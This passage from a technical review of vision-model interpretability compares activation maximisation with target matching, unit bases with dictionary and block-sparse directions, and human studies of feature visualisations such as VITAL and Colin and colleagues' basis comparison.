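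Neuroscientists ran into this problem when interpreting brain recordings. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) call the reading vector an extraction filter and the writing vector an activation pattern. In their simplest example, one channel records a signal of interest plus a heartbeat, $x_1 = s + d$, and a second records only the heartbeat, $x_2 = d$. The filter $w = (1, -1)$ recovers the signal perfectly because $x_1 - x_2 = s$. It gives both channels weights of equal size, although the second contains none of the signal. The pattern is $(1, 0)$ because a stronger signal changes only the first channel.

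Another of their examples has two groups of recordings that differ in channel 1 and have the same average in channel 2. The best linear classifier nevertheless gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, because the noise in the two channels is correlated and channel 2 helps to cancel it. Channel 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the group label, and the classifier's combination has 0.92. The covariance matrix within each group is

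$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix},$$

and multiplying it by the filter $(1, 2)$ gives $(0.42, 0)$. Adding the difference between the groups to the covariance changes only the first number. The pattern therefore has nothing in channel 2, as it should. Apart from its scale, this is the same conversion that produced the reachable targets in the last part but one: the filter says what to measure, and $\Sigma v$ says what the data look like when that measurement is high.

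Maximisation uses its vector as a list of weights, so it needs the filter, whereas matching uses its vector as part of the target, so it needs the pattern. Using the heartbeat filter for matching would set the wrong target, (10, −10), which requires a heartbeat of −10 and a signal of 20. A signal of 10 on its own produces (10, 0).

The same issue arises with sparse autoencoders. The encoder computes each feature's value from the activation vector, and the decoder reconstructs that vector by adding a multiple of each feature's direction $d_k$. These directions need not be perpendicular. For example, suppose two features have directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. An image that contains only feature 2, at strength 10, produces the activation vector (6, 8). Its inner product with $d_1$ is 6, even though feature 1 is absent. The inner product with $w_1 = (1, -0.75)$ gives the correct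 value for feature 1, which is 0 for this image and 10 for an image that contains only feature 1 at strength 10.

If a researcher instead uses $w_1$ as the matching direction with a target length of 10, the target is (8, −6). Reaching it would require a strength of 12.5 for feature 1 and −7.5 for feature 2. Most sparse autoencoders don't allow negative strengths, so they can't reach this target.

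Off-axis activation also no longer has a simple meaning here. An image with feature 1 at strength 7 and feature 2 at strength 5 has the activation vector (10, 4). Its value along $d_1$ is 10, but 3 of that comes from feature 2. Exactly matching the target along $d_1$ therefore guarantees the right strength for feature 1 only if the off-axis activation is also zero.

Flovik and Sharma ranked photographs by a feature's value, which is computed with the encoder. A target built from the decoder would use a different vector, so differences between the two sets of pictures could come from the objective or the vector. Some designs make the encoder the transpose of the decoder, which gives both objectives the same vector. But if the directions overlap, each reading then includes some of the other features, as happened with $d_1$ in the example.

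Some evidence suggests that overlapping directions are worth studying. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) compared the 256 units in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on small images with directions from several standard techniques. They scored each direction by the average similarity of the five images that activated it most. K-means, which groups activation vectors into clusters and uses the cluster centres as directions, gave the best scores. Its directions scored higher than the units and the directions from principal component analysis, independent component analysis and NMF.

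A cluster's centre describes what a group of activation vectors looks like, so it is more like a writing vector. Klindt and colleagues used it as a reading vector, though, because they chose its top images by inner product. Their result supports studying directions other than units, but it doesn't show whether the centres would work better as weights or as targets.

### Features with more than one dimension

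All of this assumes that the feature lies along a line, but many features may not. The angle of a curve, for example, returns to its starting value after a full turn, so a circle is a more natural shape for it.

Suppose two activations encode a curve's angle $\theta$ as $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. The mean over all angles is the centre of the circle, which no curve reaches. For a target $(c, 0)$ along the first axis, the squared distance is

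$$1 + c^2 - 2c\cos\theta.$$

The nearest curve is the one at 0 degrees for every positive $c$ and the one at 180 degrees for every negative $c$. At $c = 0$, all curves tie. The row would show one curve several times and then switch to its opposite. A viewer could reasonably conclude that the direction distinguishes two kinds of curve, and would never see the angles between them. Maximising at each end gives the same two images, so the problem comes from using a single direction.

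*Structuring Sparsity* reports something close to this circle in InceptionV1. Its tool, the block-sparse featurizer, resembles a sparse autoencoder but switches whole blocks of directions on or off:

$$\Phi(x) \approx \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g.$$

Here $S$ is the small set of active blocks, $D_g$ holds the directions of block $g$, and $z_g$ lists the activation's coordinates within that block. The length of $z_g$ gives the strength of the feature. The axes inside a block are arbitrary because rotated axes describe the same subspace equally well, so there is no reason to isolate one direction in a block over another.

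A single block stayed active for curves at every angle, while individual units and sparse autoencoder features each responded to a narrow range. Fel and colleagues then rotated artificial curves through a full turn and split the block's activity into harmonics. The first harmonic completes one cycle per full turn and accounts for 59% of the variance. The second completes two cycles and accounts for 18%, and it has the same value for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees. The third completes three cycles and accounts for 12%. Each harmonic occupies a plane, so capturing the combined 89% of the variance takes six dimensions.

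To find out how common such features are, the paper measured the stable rank of each block in DINOv3, which is the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction:

$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\max_i \sigma_i^2}.$$

A block has a stable rank of 1 if it uses only one direction, and 3 if it uses three equally. The average stable rank levelled off near 3, even when blocks had room for 16 dimensions. Stable rank can understate how many dimensions matter. For example, the curve block needs six dimensions to account for 89% of its variance, but its stable rank is only about 3.4 if the variance of its first harmonic is split equally between two directions.

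Blocks also described the activations more compactly, and the descriptions were shortest with two to four dimensions per block. Part of the reduction comes from listing fewer items. Naming 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, while naming 30 active directions out of 3,000 takes about 239. This is a real gain if the three directions in a block belong together, but compactness alone doesn't show that the network uses them as one feature. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a plain-language account of the work, Fel, Kowal and Byun say they wouldn't call the estimate of two to four dimensions a final answer.

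Matching adapts to blocks fairly easily. The target becomes a point inside the block, and only activity outside the block counts as off-axis. Fel and colleagues synthesised images for points along a path through a DINOv3 block, using the MACO method to keep them natural-looking. The images changed smoothly from leafy cabbage to cauliflower florets, and real patches from the same regions of the block showed the same vegetables. Maximising the length of $z_g$ would find a strong example of the feature without specifying which one, so a target point is more useful for features like these than a list of weights.

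Finding the right block is still difficult. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) built artificial activations from 128 known features, half straight and half curved, with four present in each sample. The best-matching block recovered 77% of a feature's variance on average, compared with 36% for a single sparse autoencoder direction. Grouping the autoencoder's directions after training raised its recovery to 65%, or 59% when features tended to occur together. The conditions favoured blocks because each block had enough dimensions for any of the shapes, and the number of active blocks matched the number of features present.

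Some features still split between two almost perpendicular blocks, even with exactly as many blocks as features. Jerpelea and Ananthram then made overlapping blocks compete during training, which raised the share of well-recovered features from 77% to 90% on the data with correlated features. They also trained ordinary block-sparse featurizers on DINOv3 and on CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. Most of the features they examined there were spread over several blocks, and they had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect.

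The original problem returns when a feature is split between blocks. A target inside one block holds the other block at the baseline, so it specifies only half of the feature. If the two axes of the curve circle were in separate blocks, matching along either axis would again show only two opposite curves.

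## Whether the strongest response represents what a unit does

Activation maximisation shows images from the top of a unit's range, while target matching gives a row of images running from the lowest observed value to the highest. How much this matters depends on whether the unit's weaker responses affect the network's output, and whether they have different causes from its strongest ones.

### How much of a unit's effect the top images carry

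In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set the channels of ResNet-50 to zero one at a time. For each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, they recorded whether the network still predicted the right class and how much its loss changed. (The loss rises when the network gives the right class a lower probability.) Channel $k$'s impact on image $x$, written $I_k(x)$, is the average of these two changes, each taken as a share of the network's total. It is positive if the channel helps and negative if it hurts.

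They then sorted the images from the channel's highest average activation to its lowest, and calculated how much of the total impact falls on the top fraction $\beta$:

$$TI_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i \le \beta N} |I_k(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{i \le N} |I_k(x_{(i)})|},$$

where $x_{(i)}$ is the image in place $i$ and $N$ is the number of images. If every image mattered equally, the top 10% would carry 10% of the impact. The averages for ResNet-50 were:

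| Top images included | First layer | Last block (layer4) | All layers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 0.32% | 2.01% | 1.52% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 2.74% | 13.59% | 10.22% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 12.42% | 39.38% | 31.42% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 55.23% | 84.55% | 77.46% |

MILAN, a program that describes units in words, uses only the top 15 images, which account for 0.26% of the average channel's impact. This share is small mainly because 15 is a tiny fraction of 50,000 images. In layer4, each of the top 100 images has about ten times the average impact, and an image from the bottom half has less than a third of the average. Oikarinen and Weng describe the impact as spread quite evenly over all inputs, which fits the first layer much better than layer4. But even in layer4, the top 5,000 images account for only about 39% of the impact, and visualisations show far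 fewer images than that.

Setting a channel to zero probably understates the importance of the top images, those that activate it most strongly. The channel is somewhat active on most images, and the later layers were trained with that activity present. Zeroing the channel removes this usual level as well as the variation around it, so it has an effect even on images with ordinary activation. Replacing the channel with its mean would barely affect those images, so the top images would presumably account for a larger share of the total effect.

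Images that activate a unit less strongly can also be of a different kind. Oikarinen and Weng divided the activation range of some layer4 units into eight equal bands and plotted the classes of the images in each band. Unit 136 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but dog-like animals dominate its lower bands. Unit 140 responds to birds throughout its range, but the types of bird vary with the level of activation. These examples don't show how common such shifts are.

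A row of matched images could reveal a shift like this, though less reliably than one might expect. For one randomly selected layer4 unit, the highest value is about 8.5, but only 1% of images exceed about 2.6 and only 10% exceed about 1.2. In a row of eight evenly spaced targets from 0 to 8.5, the top five would represent fewer than 1% of the images, and only one or two would represent the 90% below 1.2. Dey and colleagues also space their targets evenly, but their rows start from negative values and use single positions instead of averages. The numbers would therefore differ, but strong responses would probably still be heavily overrepresented. Spacing the targets by number of images would correct this, but it would also crowd them near zero, a problem Dey and colleagues ran into in 2020.

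### Descriptions that cover the whole range

Descriptions in words are easier to test across the range than pictures are. Oikarinen and Weng's own method, Linear Explanations, describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts:

$$s(x) = w_1\, P(\text{dog} \mid x) + w_2\, P(\text{pet} \mid x) + \dots,$$

where each $P$ is the probability that the concept is present in image $x$. SigLIP, a model trained to match images with text, can estimate these probabilities. The method chooses the concepts and weights that best predict the unit's value on all the images, not just the top ones.

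For layer4 of ResNet-50, the predictions on new images had an average correlation of 0.38 with the unit's real values. The best earlier method, CLIP-Dissect, which uses the top 100 images, reached 0.19. But the linear explanations contained 4.7 concepts on average, while CLIP-Dissect's contained only one, so some of the improvement may come from the linear explanations being longer.

A harder test replaces the unit's real activations with the predicted ones and measures how well the network still works. On a scale where using the unit's mean scores 0 and a perfect prediction scores 1, Linear Explanations scored 0.07 and the earlier methods about 0.02 or less. Describing the whole range therefore helped, but still left out nearly everything the unit contributed.

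*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used human raters to compare explanations. Each rater saw a description and 15 images, and selected those that contained the described concept. The study covered 100 random units each from ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, with 180 images per unit and three raters per image. A description scored well if the raters' selections correlated with the unit's activation across its range. This time Linear Explanations could use only one concept per unit.

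Linear Explanations still came first, with an average correlation of 0.21, compared with 0.15 for CLIP-Dissect. MAIA and DnD, which use language models to write descriptions, scored 0.11 and 0.10. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute these lower scores partly to the two methods' focus on the top images, which makes the descriptions too specific. For example, "red racing car on a track" might fit every top image of a unit that also responds, more weakly, to other cars. *Beyond Top Activations* suggests that Linear Explanations did best because it was the only method fitted to the entire range of activations.

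Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect is less certain than its average scores suggest. Because raters make mistakes, the analysis combined their answers with a starting estimate from SigLIP, which Linear Explanations also uses. Without that estimate, Linear Explanations scored 0.126 to CLIP-Dissect's 0.102 on ResNet-50, and 0.102 to 0.093 on ViT-B/16, and neither difference was statistically significant. A correlation of 0.21 also accounts for only about 4% of the variation in a unit's values, so even the best one-concept description explains little about most of their range.

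### Weak responses as interference

Defenders of maximisation can reasonably reply that a unit's strong responses may be the clearest evidence of what it detects, while many of its weak ones may be interference, which is activity caused by other features whose directions overlap with the unit's. We would expect such interference under the superposition that Colin and colleagues describe.

Suppose a unit detects snow, which appears in 1% of images and produces values around 10, with a standard deviation of 1. In all other images, interference produces values around 0, with a standard deviation of 2. More than 99% of the images with values above 8 then contain snow, and practically none of those with values between 3 and 5 do. Pictures from the middle of the range would accurately show what produces those values, but that is mostly interference rather than the snow the unit detects.

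Oikarinen and Weng's ablations show that weaker responses change the output, but interference would change it too. Their measure adds up absolute values, so it counts a response that hurts the prediction the same as one that helps. For example, out of 1,000 images, a unit could help by 5.6 on each of the 20 with the strongest responses. On each of the other 980, interference could shift the result by 1, half the time for better and half for worse. The top 2% of images would then account for 10.3% of the absolute impact, almost exactly the figure for ResNet-50, but all of the unit's net benefit.

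Adding up the impacts with their signs would help tell these cases apart, but not conclusively, because other units may have learned to cancel the interference. Removing one unit would then leave the others compensating for interference that is no longer there, which would hurt the predictions even if the unit's weak responses carried no useful information.

Interference could produce a theme as recognisable as the dogs in unit 136's lower range. If the direction for dogs overlaps with the one for snow, every dog raises the snow unit a little. Some of the photographs may also show dogs in snow. Because interference can follow a pattern, a description that predicts weak responses well doesn't prove that the network uses them.

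A better test is whether the network uses the dog response. Layer4's averaged channels feed directly into ResNet-50's classifier, so a researcher can check whether unit 136 has positive weights for the dog classes. If it does, and removing its moderate activations makes the network worse at recognising dogs, it would be hard to dismiss those responses as interference. If the weights favour only snow-related classes, the top images are probably the better guide to the unit's role.

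### Activations that no photograph produces

Synthesis can also push the score beyond its natural range, because gradient ascent keeps changing the image for as long as the score rises. One way it can do this is by repeating a feature. Suppose the score is a channel's average over 100 positions, and a photograph of one eye gives the channel a value of 20 at five positions and zero elsewhere, for an average of 1. An image with eyes spread over 40 positions can average 8 with no higher value at each eye. The image correctly shows that eyes raise the score, but it puts the network in a state it may never enter in ordinary use.

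*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) reports a large gap between the activations that synthesised and natural images produced in a standard ResNet-50. The gap was smaller in a version trained to resist tiny image changes designed to fool it. For some units in that version, the strongest photographs produced slightly higher activations than the synthesised images.

Other measurements on a standard ResNet-50 gave the opposite result. Görgün compared synthesised images for 90 intermediate units with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. A randomly chosen image synthesised by Fourier-based maximisation activated the unit more strongly than a randomly chosen photograph from this group only about 31% of the time, and one made with MACO only about 26% of the time. Differences in layers and settings may explain the disagreement. Researchers can't assume that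 a synthesised image's activation exceeds the natural range, or even reaches the top of it, but they can easily check by reporting it next to the highest natural activation.

### Whether synthetic images take the same path

Two images can give a unit the same value while activating very different units in earlier layers. Geirhos and colleagues therefore tested whether a network processes visualisations the same way as natural images. They used the output units of InceptionV1 because each stands for a known class. If a visualisation of the "cat" unit shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

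For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations of two images, which is high if the same units are among the most active for both. They did this for pairs of photographs from the same class ($\rho_{\text{same}}$), pairs from different classes ($\rho_{\text{diff}}$), and pairs made up of a photograph and a visualisation of its class ($\rho_{\text{vis}}$). They then put the results on a common scale:

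$$\frac{\rho_{\text{vis}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}.$$

A score of 1 means the visualisation is as similar to a photograph of its class as another photograph of that class is, and 0 means it is no more similar than a photograph from a different class. The test covered ten randomly chosen classes, with ten visualisations each, and left out photographs that the network misclassified. It used a sample because comparing every pair of photographs in the validation set at all 138 layers and sub-layers would have taken about 1,800 years of computing.

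The scores were close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

The low scores could arise because the network processes any unfamiliar image differently. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with photographs from ImageNet-V2, which has the same classes as ImageNet but on which standard models are 10 to 15% less accurate, and from NINCO, which has no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these datasets were much more similar to each other than the visualisations were to ImageNet photographs. An ordinary change of dataset is therefore not enough to explain the low scores.

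Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images. For the method and network they tested, their results are strong evidence that a visualisation isn't a typical example of its class. They are weaker evidence against the claim that it shows what causes a unit to respond. Photographs of cats also share furniture, lighting and an overall layout, which all contribute to the correlation. A visualisation showing only the cat would therefore be less similar to the photographs, even if it correctly showed the cause. This seems unlikely to explain scores near 0 in the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects, but a comparison restricted to the units that contribute to the class score would be more convincing.

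The result also applies more to synthesis than to maximisation. The top photographs for a unit pass the test by definition, because they are natural images. An image synthesised to match a target vector could fail it, even if the target came from a photograph, because many patterns in earlier layers might produce similar activations in the target layer.

Another result in the paper applies to any image that maximises a unit, however natural it looks. Suppose the values of two units depend only on the same quantity, which ranges from 0 to 1. The first unit stays at its minimum until the quantity reaches one half, then climbs to its maximum at 1. The second climbs to its maximum by one half and stays there. A researcher could get the same minimal and maximal images for both units, even though at one half the first is at its minimum and the second is at its maximum.

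Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing the two extreme images and their values can't guarantee a better prediction for other images than guessing halfway between the extremes. This is a worst-case result, and it is not known how often trained units are this unpredictable. An image matched to a middle value would distinguish the two units in the example, although no short row of images can determine a unit's value for every possible input. The paper also shows that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations misleading while barely changing how it processes ordinary images.

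### Matching the statistics of real images

VITAL drops maximisation to try to keep the activations of synthesised images close to natural ones. It starts with a set of reference images for the unit, usually 50, and adjusts the new image until the values in each channel of several earlier layers are distributed much as they are for the reference images.

To compare two distributions, VITAL sorts a channel's values from highest to lowest and pairs them by rank. If $z_{(i)}$ is the channel's $i$-th highest value in the new image, $\bar{z}'_{(i)}$ is the average $i$-th highest value over the reference images, and $P$ is the number of positions, the loss for the channel is

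$$L = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \big(z_{(i)} - \bar{z}'_{(i)}\big)^2.$$

Suppose an eye channel has four positions and its sorted reference values are 9, 1, 0 and 0. An image covered in eyes might give 9, 9, 8 and 7, for a loss of 44.25. An image with values 0, 9, 1 and 0 has a loss of zero, because sorting puts them in the reference order. The loss therefore penalises repeated eyes but doesn't depend on where the eye is.

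VITAL's loss ignores position and is computed separately for each channel, so it doesn't directly require eyes, ears and nose to be realistically arranged. Görgün reports that VITAL loses local detail and has trouble with complex scenes. Its image of a Persian cat has an unrealistic structure, and people found its images of an ambulance and a vacuum cleaner hard to interpret.

Matching whole distributions would also copy irrelevant content. If most of the reference images for a beak unit show birds on grass, the method would reproduce the grass. For intermediate units, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score before matching. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the unit and divides its value among the earlier activations that contributed to it. For example, a grass activation of 8 with a relevance of 0 becomes 0, and a beak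 activation of 6 with a relevance of 0.9 becomes 5.4.

VITAL requires the image to match natural activity, as in target matching, but only the activity that contributes to the unit, which is close to what defenders of maximisation want to isolate. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a visualisation of a grass unit showing a realistic cow on grass would pass their test and still mislead the viewer. VITAL relies on relevance scores to remove the cow, so the result depends on how accurate those scores are.

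The standard version leaves out relevance for class units. When Görgün included relevance for agarics, a kind of mushroom, the image concentrated on the cap and lost much of the rest. This image may better reflect how the network recognises the class, but it is harder for a person to identify.

VITAL's images are much easier to recognise than those from maximisation. CLIP, which was not used to make them, identified the right class for 66.6% of the ResNet-50 class images, compared with 12.9% for MACO and 69.1% for real photographs. Some of this advantage comes from the method's use of 50 photographs of the class. Replacing them with unrelated photographs would defeat the method, and just adding 20 images from other classes lowered CLIP's accuracy to 47.3%.

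Görgün also ran a user study with 58 participants, which had three parts:

- For ten classes, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well each image matched the class name.
- For ten intermediate units, they rated how well images from VITAL and MACO matched crops that strongly activated the unit.
- For nine more images, they wrote a short description without knowing the class, and a language model measured how similar it was to the class name.

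VITAL received about ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as the other methods in the first two parts. In the third, its median similarity was more than 0.2 higher, and its weakest images scored close to 0.5, compared with about 0.25 for the others. The free descriptions are the best evidence, because participants had no label to guide them. The rating task for intermediate units inherently favours VITAL, because VITAL synthesises its images to resemble the same kind of crops that participants compared them with.

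In a second study, 42 participants used visualisations to predict how covering part of an image would affect a unit. For nine intermediate units, they answered correctly 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with Fourier-based maximisation. These percentages are consistent with 126 answers per method, in which case VITAL led MACO by only eight correct answers. For the four class units, participants scored 100% with both VITAL and DeepInversion, another method that uses feature statistics, and 92.9% with MACO. VITAL's advantage was much smaller when people predicted a unit's behaviour than when they rated or named its images.

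VITAL seems to correct unnatural activations. When compared with each unit's 50 most activating photographs, its images produced the stronger activation about 56% of the time. They therefore activated the units about as strongly as those photographs did, even though VITAL does not maximise activation.

VITAL covers only the top of a unit's activation range. For an intermediate unit, it cuts the training images into patches, ranks them by the unit's average activation and uses the top 50 as references. It can also sort a larger group of top patches into clusters and synthesise an image for each cluster, which separated burritos from dog bodies for channel 485 of ResNet-50. But if a unit responds to something only moderately, as unit 136 does to dogs, patches showing it are unlikely to be in the top group. The loss would work just as well with references from the middle of the range, so a researcher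 could make a separate image for each activation level.

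## What tests with human participants show

Researchers who test visualisations on people can vary the objective, the source of the images or the basis. A result about one of these choices is weak evidence about the other two. In all the main experiments below, participants choose between two options, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

### Ordered and shuffled rows

Dey and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can see a property change along a row of matched patches. For each direction, they showed 22 participants the row in its correct order and a shuffled version, and asked them to pick the one with a coherent transition from left to right. Dey and colleagues reason that someone who can't tell the two apart can't have interpreted the direction, because continuity is the defining feature of the row.

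In every AlexNet layer, participants did better on average with principal components than with units. The differences were largest in the second convolutional layer (conv2) and the first two fully connected layers (fc1 and fc2). The paper's abstract calls the components ["significantly more interpretable"]. Because only 22 people took part, the agreement between layers is more convincing than the gap in any one layer. If individual accuracies had a standard deviation of 15 points, each average would have a standard error of about 3 points.

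The task measures whether people can see an order, which is easier than working out what a direction means. Someone could choose correctly because the patches gradually get darker, or change from close-ups to landscapes, without knowing what the network uses the direction for.

Both kinds of row used patches retrieved by target matching, so the experiment varies only the basis. The result would have been the same whether maximisation was better or worse than target matching for both bases.

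Units may also have scored lower because matching follows low-variance directions poorly, though this is an inference from the earlier variance calculation, not a finding of the paper. In a row for a typical unit in a wide layer, the patches' actual values might hardly change, so the "correct" order would be almost as arbitrary as the shuffled one. Participants would then score close to 50% even if the unit responded clearly to stripes.

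The large differences in fc1 and fc2 fit this explanation, since those layers have 4,096 units each. The difference in conv2 fits less well, because that layer has only a few hundred. Dey and colleagues also present their results as comparing the most important directions in each basis, ranked by variance. Matching should follow the highest-variance units better than typical ones. Comparing each patch's actual value with its target value would be a simple check. If the two agree closely for components but not for units, at least some of the gap comes from the rows rather than the units.

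### Photographs and synthesised images

Earlier experiments used maximisation and varied the source of the images. *Exemplary natural images explain CNN activations better than state-of-the-art feature visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) was the first study to measure the interpretability of network units with psychophysics, the experimental study of perception. Participants saw images that activated an InceptionV1 unit very strongly and others that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new images also activated it strongly.

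Images synthesised with Olah and colleagues' method helped participants, but photographs helped more. Experts did not do significantly better than lay people. Many of the same researchers later repeated the main comparison online with some of the original units and again found photographs more informative.

That result counts against synthesised images as a practical aid, but people can succeed at the task with a wrong theory of what the unit detects. Unit 379 detects curves, and its top photographs include clocks. A participant who concludes that it detects clocks will still correctly choose a new photograph of a clock over one of a lawn. Reference photographs share correlated features like this with the photographs in the question, whereas a synthesised curve doesn't. People's better performance with photographs therefore doesn't show that photographs help them identify what causes the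 response.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, asked people to predict the effect of an intervention. They took photographs that strongly activated an InceptionV1 unit and covered part of each with a square 90 pixels wide, filled with the average colour of the pixels underneath. For each photograph, they found the square positions that left the unit's activation highest and lowest. Participants saw both versions and chose the one they thought activated the unit more.

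Each participant either saw no reference images or had nine of one of these kinds:

- synthesised images, optimised to be diverse;
- the photographs that activated the unit most strongly;
- a mixture of five photographs and four synthesised images;
- photographs blurred everywhere except in the patch that mattered most to the unit.

Each of the five conditions had 50 online participants, who each answered 18 main questions about units from nine layers. Their accuracy was 60 ± 3% (two standard errors) without references and 67 ± 4% with synthesised images, which the abstract rounds to 68%. With the other kinds of reference, it ranged from 66 ± 3% to 67 ± 5%. Only the condition without references differed significantly from the others. The paper's two first authors also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants.

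These accuracies are easier to interpret after allowing for guessing. Suppose a participant knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest. The expected accuracy is then

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = 2a - 1.$$

If participants either knew the answer or guessed, those without references would have known it 20% of the time, and those with synthesised images 34% of the time. This model is crude, but it shows that the references helped modestly and that most answers were still guesses.

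Simple rules reached nearly the same accuracy. Always choosing the version where the main object stayed visible gave 63 ± 1%, and choosing the version whose square covered the less varied pixels gave 63%. Participants may have used similar rules when the references were unclear.

Of these experiments, this is the most direct test of the claim that synthesis separates causes from correlates, and its results don't support that claim. The margins for synthesised images and photographs combine to about 5 points, so the results would still fit a true difference of a few points either way, including a small advantage for synthesis.

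The squares may also have been too large to reveal the advantage. A square that covers most of a clock hides both the round edge and the hands, so participants would predict the same effect whether they thought the unit detected curves or clocks. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the squares' fixed size and shape limit how precisely they can cover the part that matters. A stronger test would use photographs in which the feature that activates the unit and the feature that usually appears with it are in different places.

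Accuracy also varied more between units than between kinds of reference. Participants did well on some units with any kind of reference, but scored clearly below 50% on one unit in an early layer. Questions tended to be easier when the two squares had very different effects on the activation. In Görgün's later test with partly covered images, participants were right far more often, even with maximised images, so the percentages depend heavily on which units and images researchers choose.

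Like Borowski's experiment, this one mainly varies the image source. Both the synthesised images and the photographs showed what maximises a unit's value, so neither experiment provides evidence about target matching.

### More networks and automatic scoring

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended Borowski's task to nine networks in *Scale alone does not improve mechanistic interpretability in vision models*. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, using two kinds of explanation. People found larger models no easier to interpret. The study adds the network as a factor, separate from the objective, the source and the basis.

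Experiments of that size are expensive, so *Measuring per-unit interpretability at scale without humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a program. The program calculates how similar each of the two new images looks to the reference images, and a classifier uses those similarities to choose one of the two. The resulting machine interpretability score correlated strongly with the human results from 2023. According to Colin and colleagues' summary of the findings, most networks have many interpretable units and differ mainly in how many very uninterpretable ones they have.

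The same program could score patches chosen by target matching, which would let researchers look for a difference between the objectives before recruiting anyone. But its agreement with people was measured in experiments on strongly activating images. Matched patches could differ in ways that people notice but the program doesn't detect, so researchers would have to validate it again.

### Units and dictionary directions

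The March 2026 version of *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* reports the largest comparison of bases. Colin and colleagues recruited 481 participants for three online experiments. They analysed the answers of 392, excluding people who scored too low on practice or attention questions or whose completion times were too unusual.

Each participant saw explanations of only units or only dictionary directions. In each trial, one panel showed nine photographs that strongly activated the unit or direction, and another showed nine contrasting photographs. Participants then chose which of two new photographs shared the pattern in the first panel. After nine practice trials, they completed 40 trials, each for a different unit or direction.

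For ResNet-50, Colin and colleagues started with 80 units that the 2023 study had used. For each unit they drew nine photographs at random from the 150 that activated it most strongly and, for contrast, nine from the 20 that activated it least. They made ten such trials per unit, so the results didn't depend on a single set of photographs.

To find a matching dictionary direction, the researchers took the 300 photographs that activated the unit most and applied CRAFT, which uses NMF, to the activations of the unit's whole layer. This gave ten directions, and they kept the one that was strongest in the most photographs. Choosing at random might have given a direction that captured only noise, and choosing by importance to the network's predictions would have favoured the dictionary, since they hadn't chosen the units that way. They then ranked photographs by activation along the chosen direction,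 just as they had ranked them by the unit's activation.

The first experiment and Borowski's task share a weakness: participants can choose correctly without identifying what the unit responds to. If a unit responds to fish scales, its top photographs show fish and its bottom ones might show dogs. Participants can then choose the new photograph of a fish without noticing the scales. Colin and colleagues give an example in which it is easy to see that a unit does not respond to monkeys, but hard to say what it does respond to.

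In the second experiment, they therefore chose contrasting photographs with the same class labels as the top ones. When there weren't enough of these, they used photographs from related classes in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. This worked for all but one unit, which they excluded. The third experiment applied the same control to 80 units of VGG16, an older convolutional network.

| Experiment | Network | Same-class control | Units | Dictionary directions |
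|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| I | ResNet-50 | No | 78.8 ± 1.5% | 83.5 ± 1.4% |
| II | ResNet-50 | Yes | 76.2 ± 1.6% | 85.1 ± 1.4% |
| III | VGG16 | Yes | 77.1 ± 1.6% | 81.5 ± 1.5% |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals, and the difference between the bases was statistically significant in all three experiments. The correction for guessing implies that participants in the second experiment knew the answer in about 70% of the dictionary trials and 52% of the unit trials.

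The intervals are about as wide as they would be if every response were independent. Responses about the same unit probably aren't independent, so the averages could vary more with a different set of 80 units than the intervals suggest. A reversal is still unlikely, at least for these two networks, because all three results are in the same direction.

The advantage of the dictionary grew with depth. Participants did better with dictionary directions from later layers, with correlations between layer depth and performance of 0.35 for ResNet-50 and 0.38 for VGG16. The correlations for units were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

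Colin and colleagues also estimated how much the class scores depended on each direction, since a clear direction would be of little use if it didn't affect the network's output. They found no significant difference between units and dictionary directions in ResNet-50, but in VGG16 the scores depended slightly more on dictionary directions.

The choice of basis affected which network looked more interpretable. ResNet-50 did significantly better than VGG16 with dictionary directions, but not with units. The machine interpretability score, which is based on units, was higher for VGG16 (89.27%) than for ResNet-50 (87.40%). One possible reason is that ResNet-50 spreads its patterns over more units. Its dictionary directions averaged 0.40, compared with 0.45 for VGG16, on a scale where 0 means a direction is spread evenly over all the units and 1 means it coincides with a single unit.

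This experiment compares units with fitted directions, using photographs selected by maximisation for both. Units did worse here too, so target matching probably doesn't explain the whole gap between units and fitted directions in Dey and colleagues' experiment. The evidence is indirect, because one experiment used NMF directions and the other used principal components, and the networks also differed.

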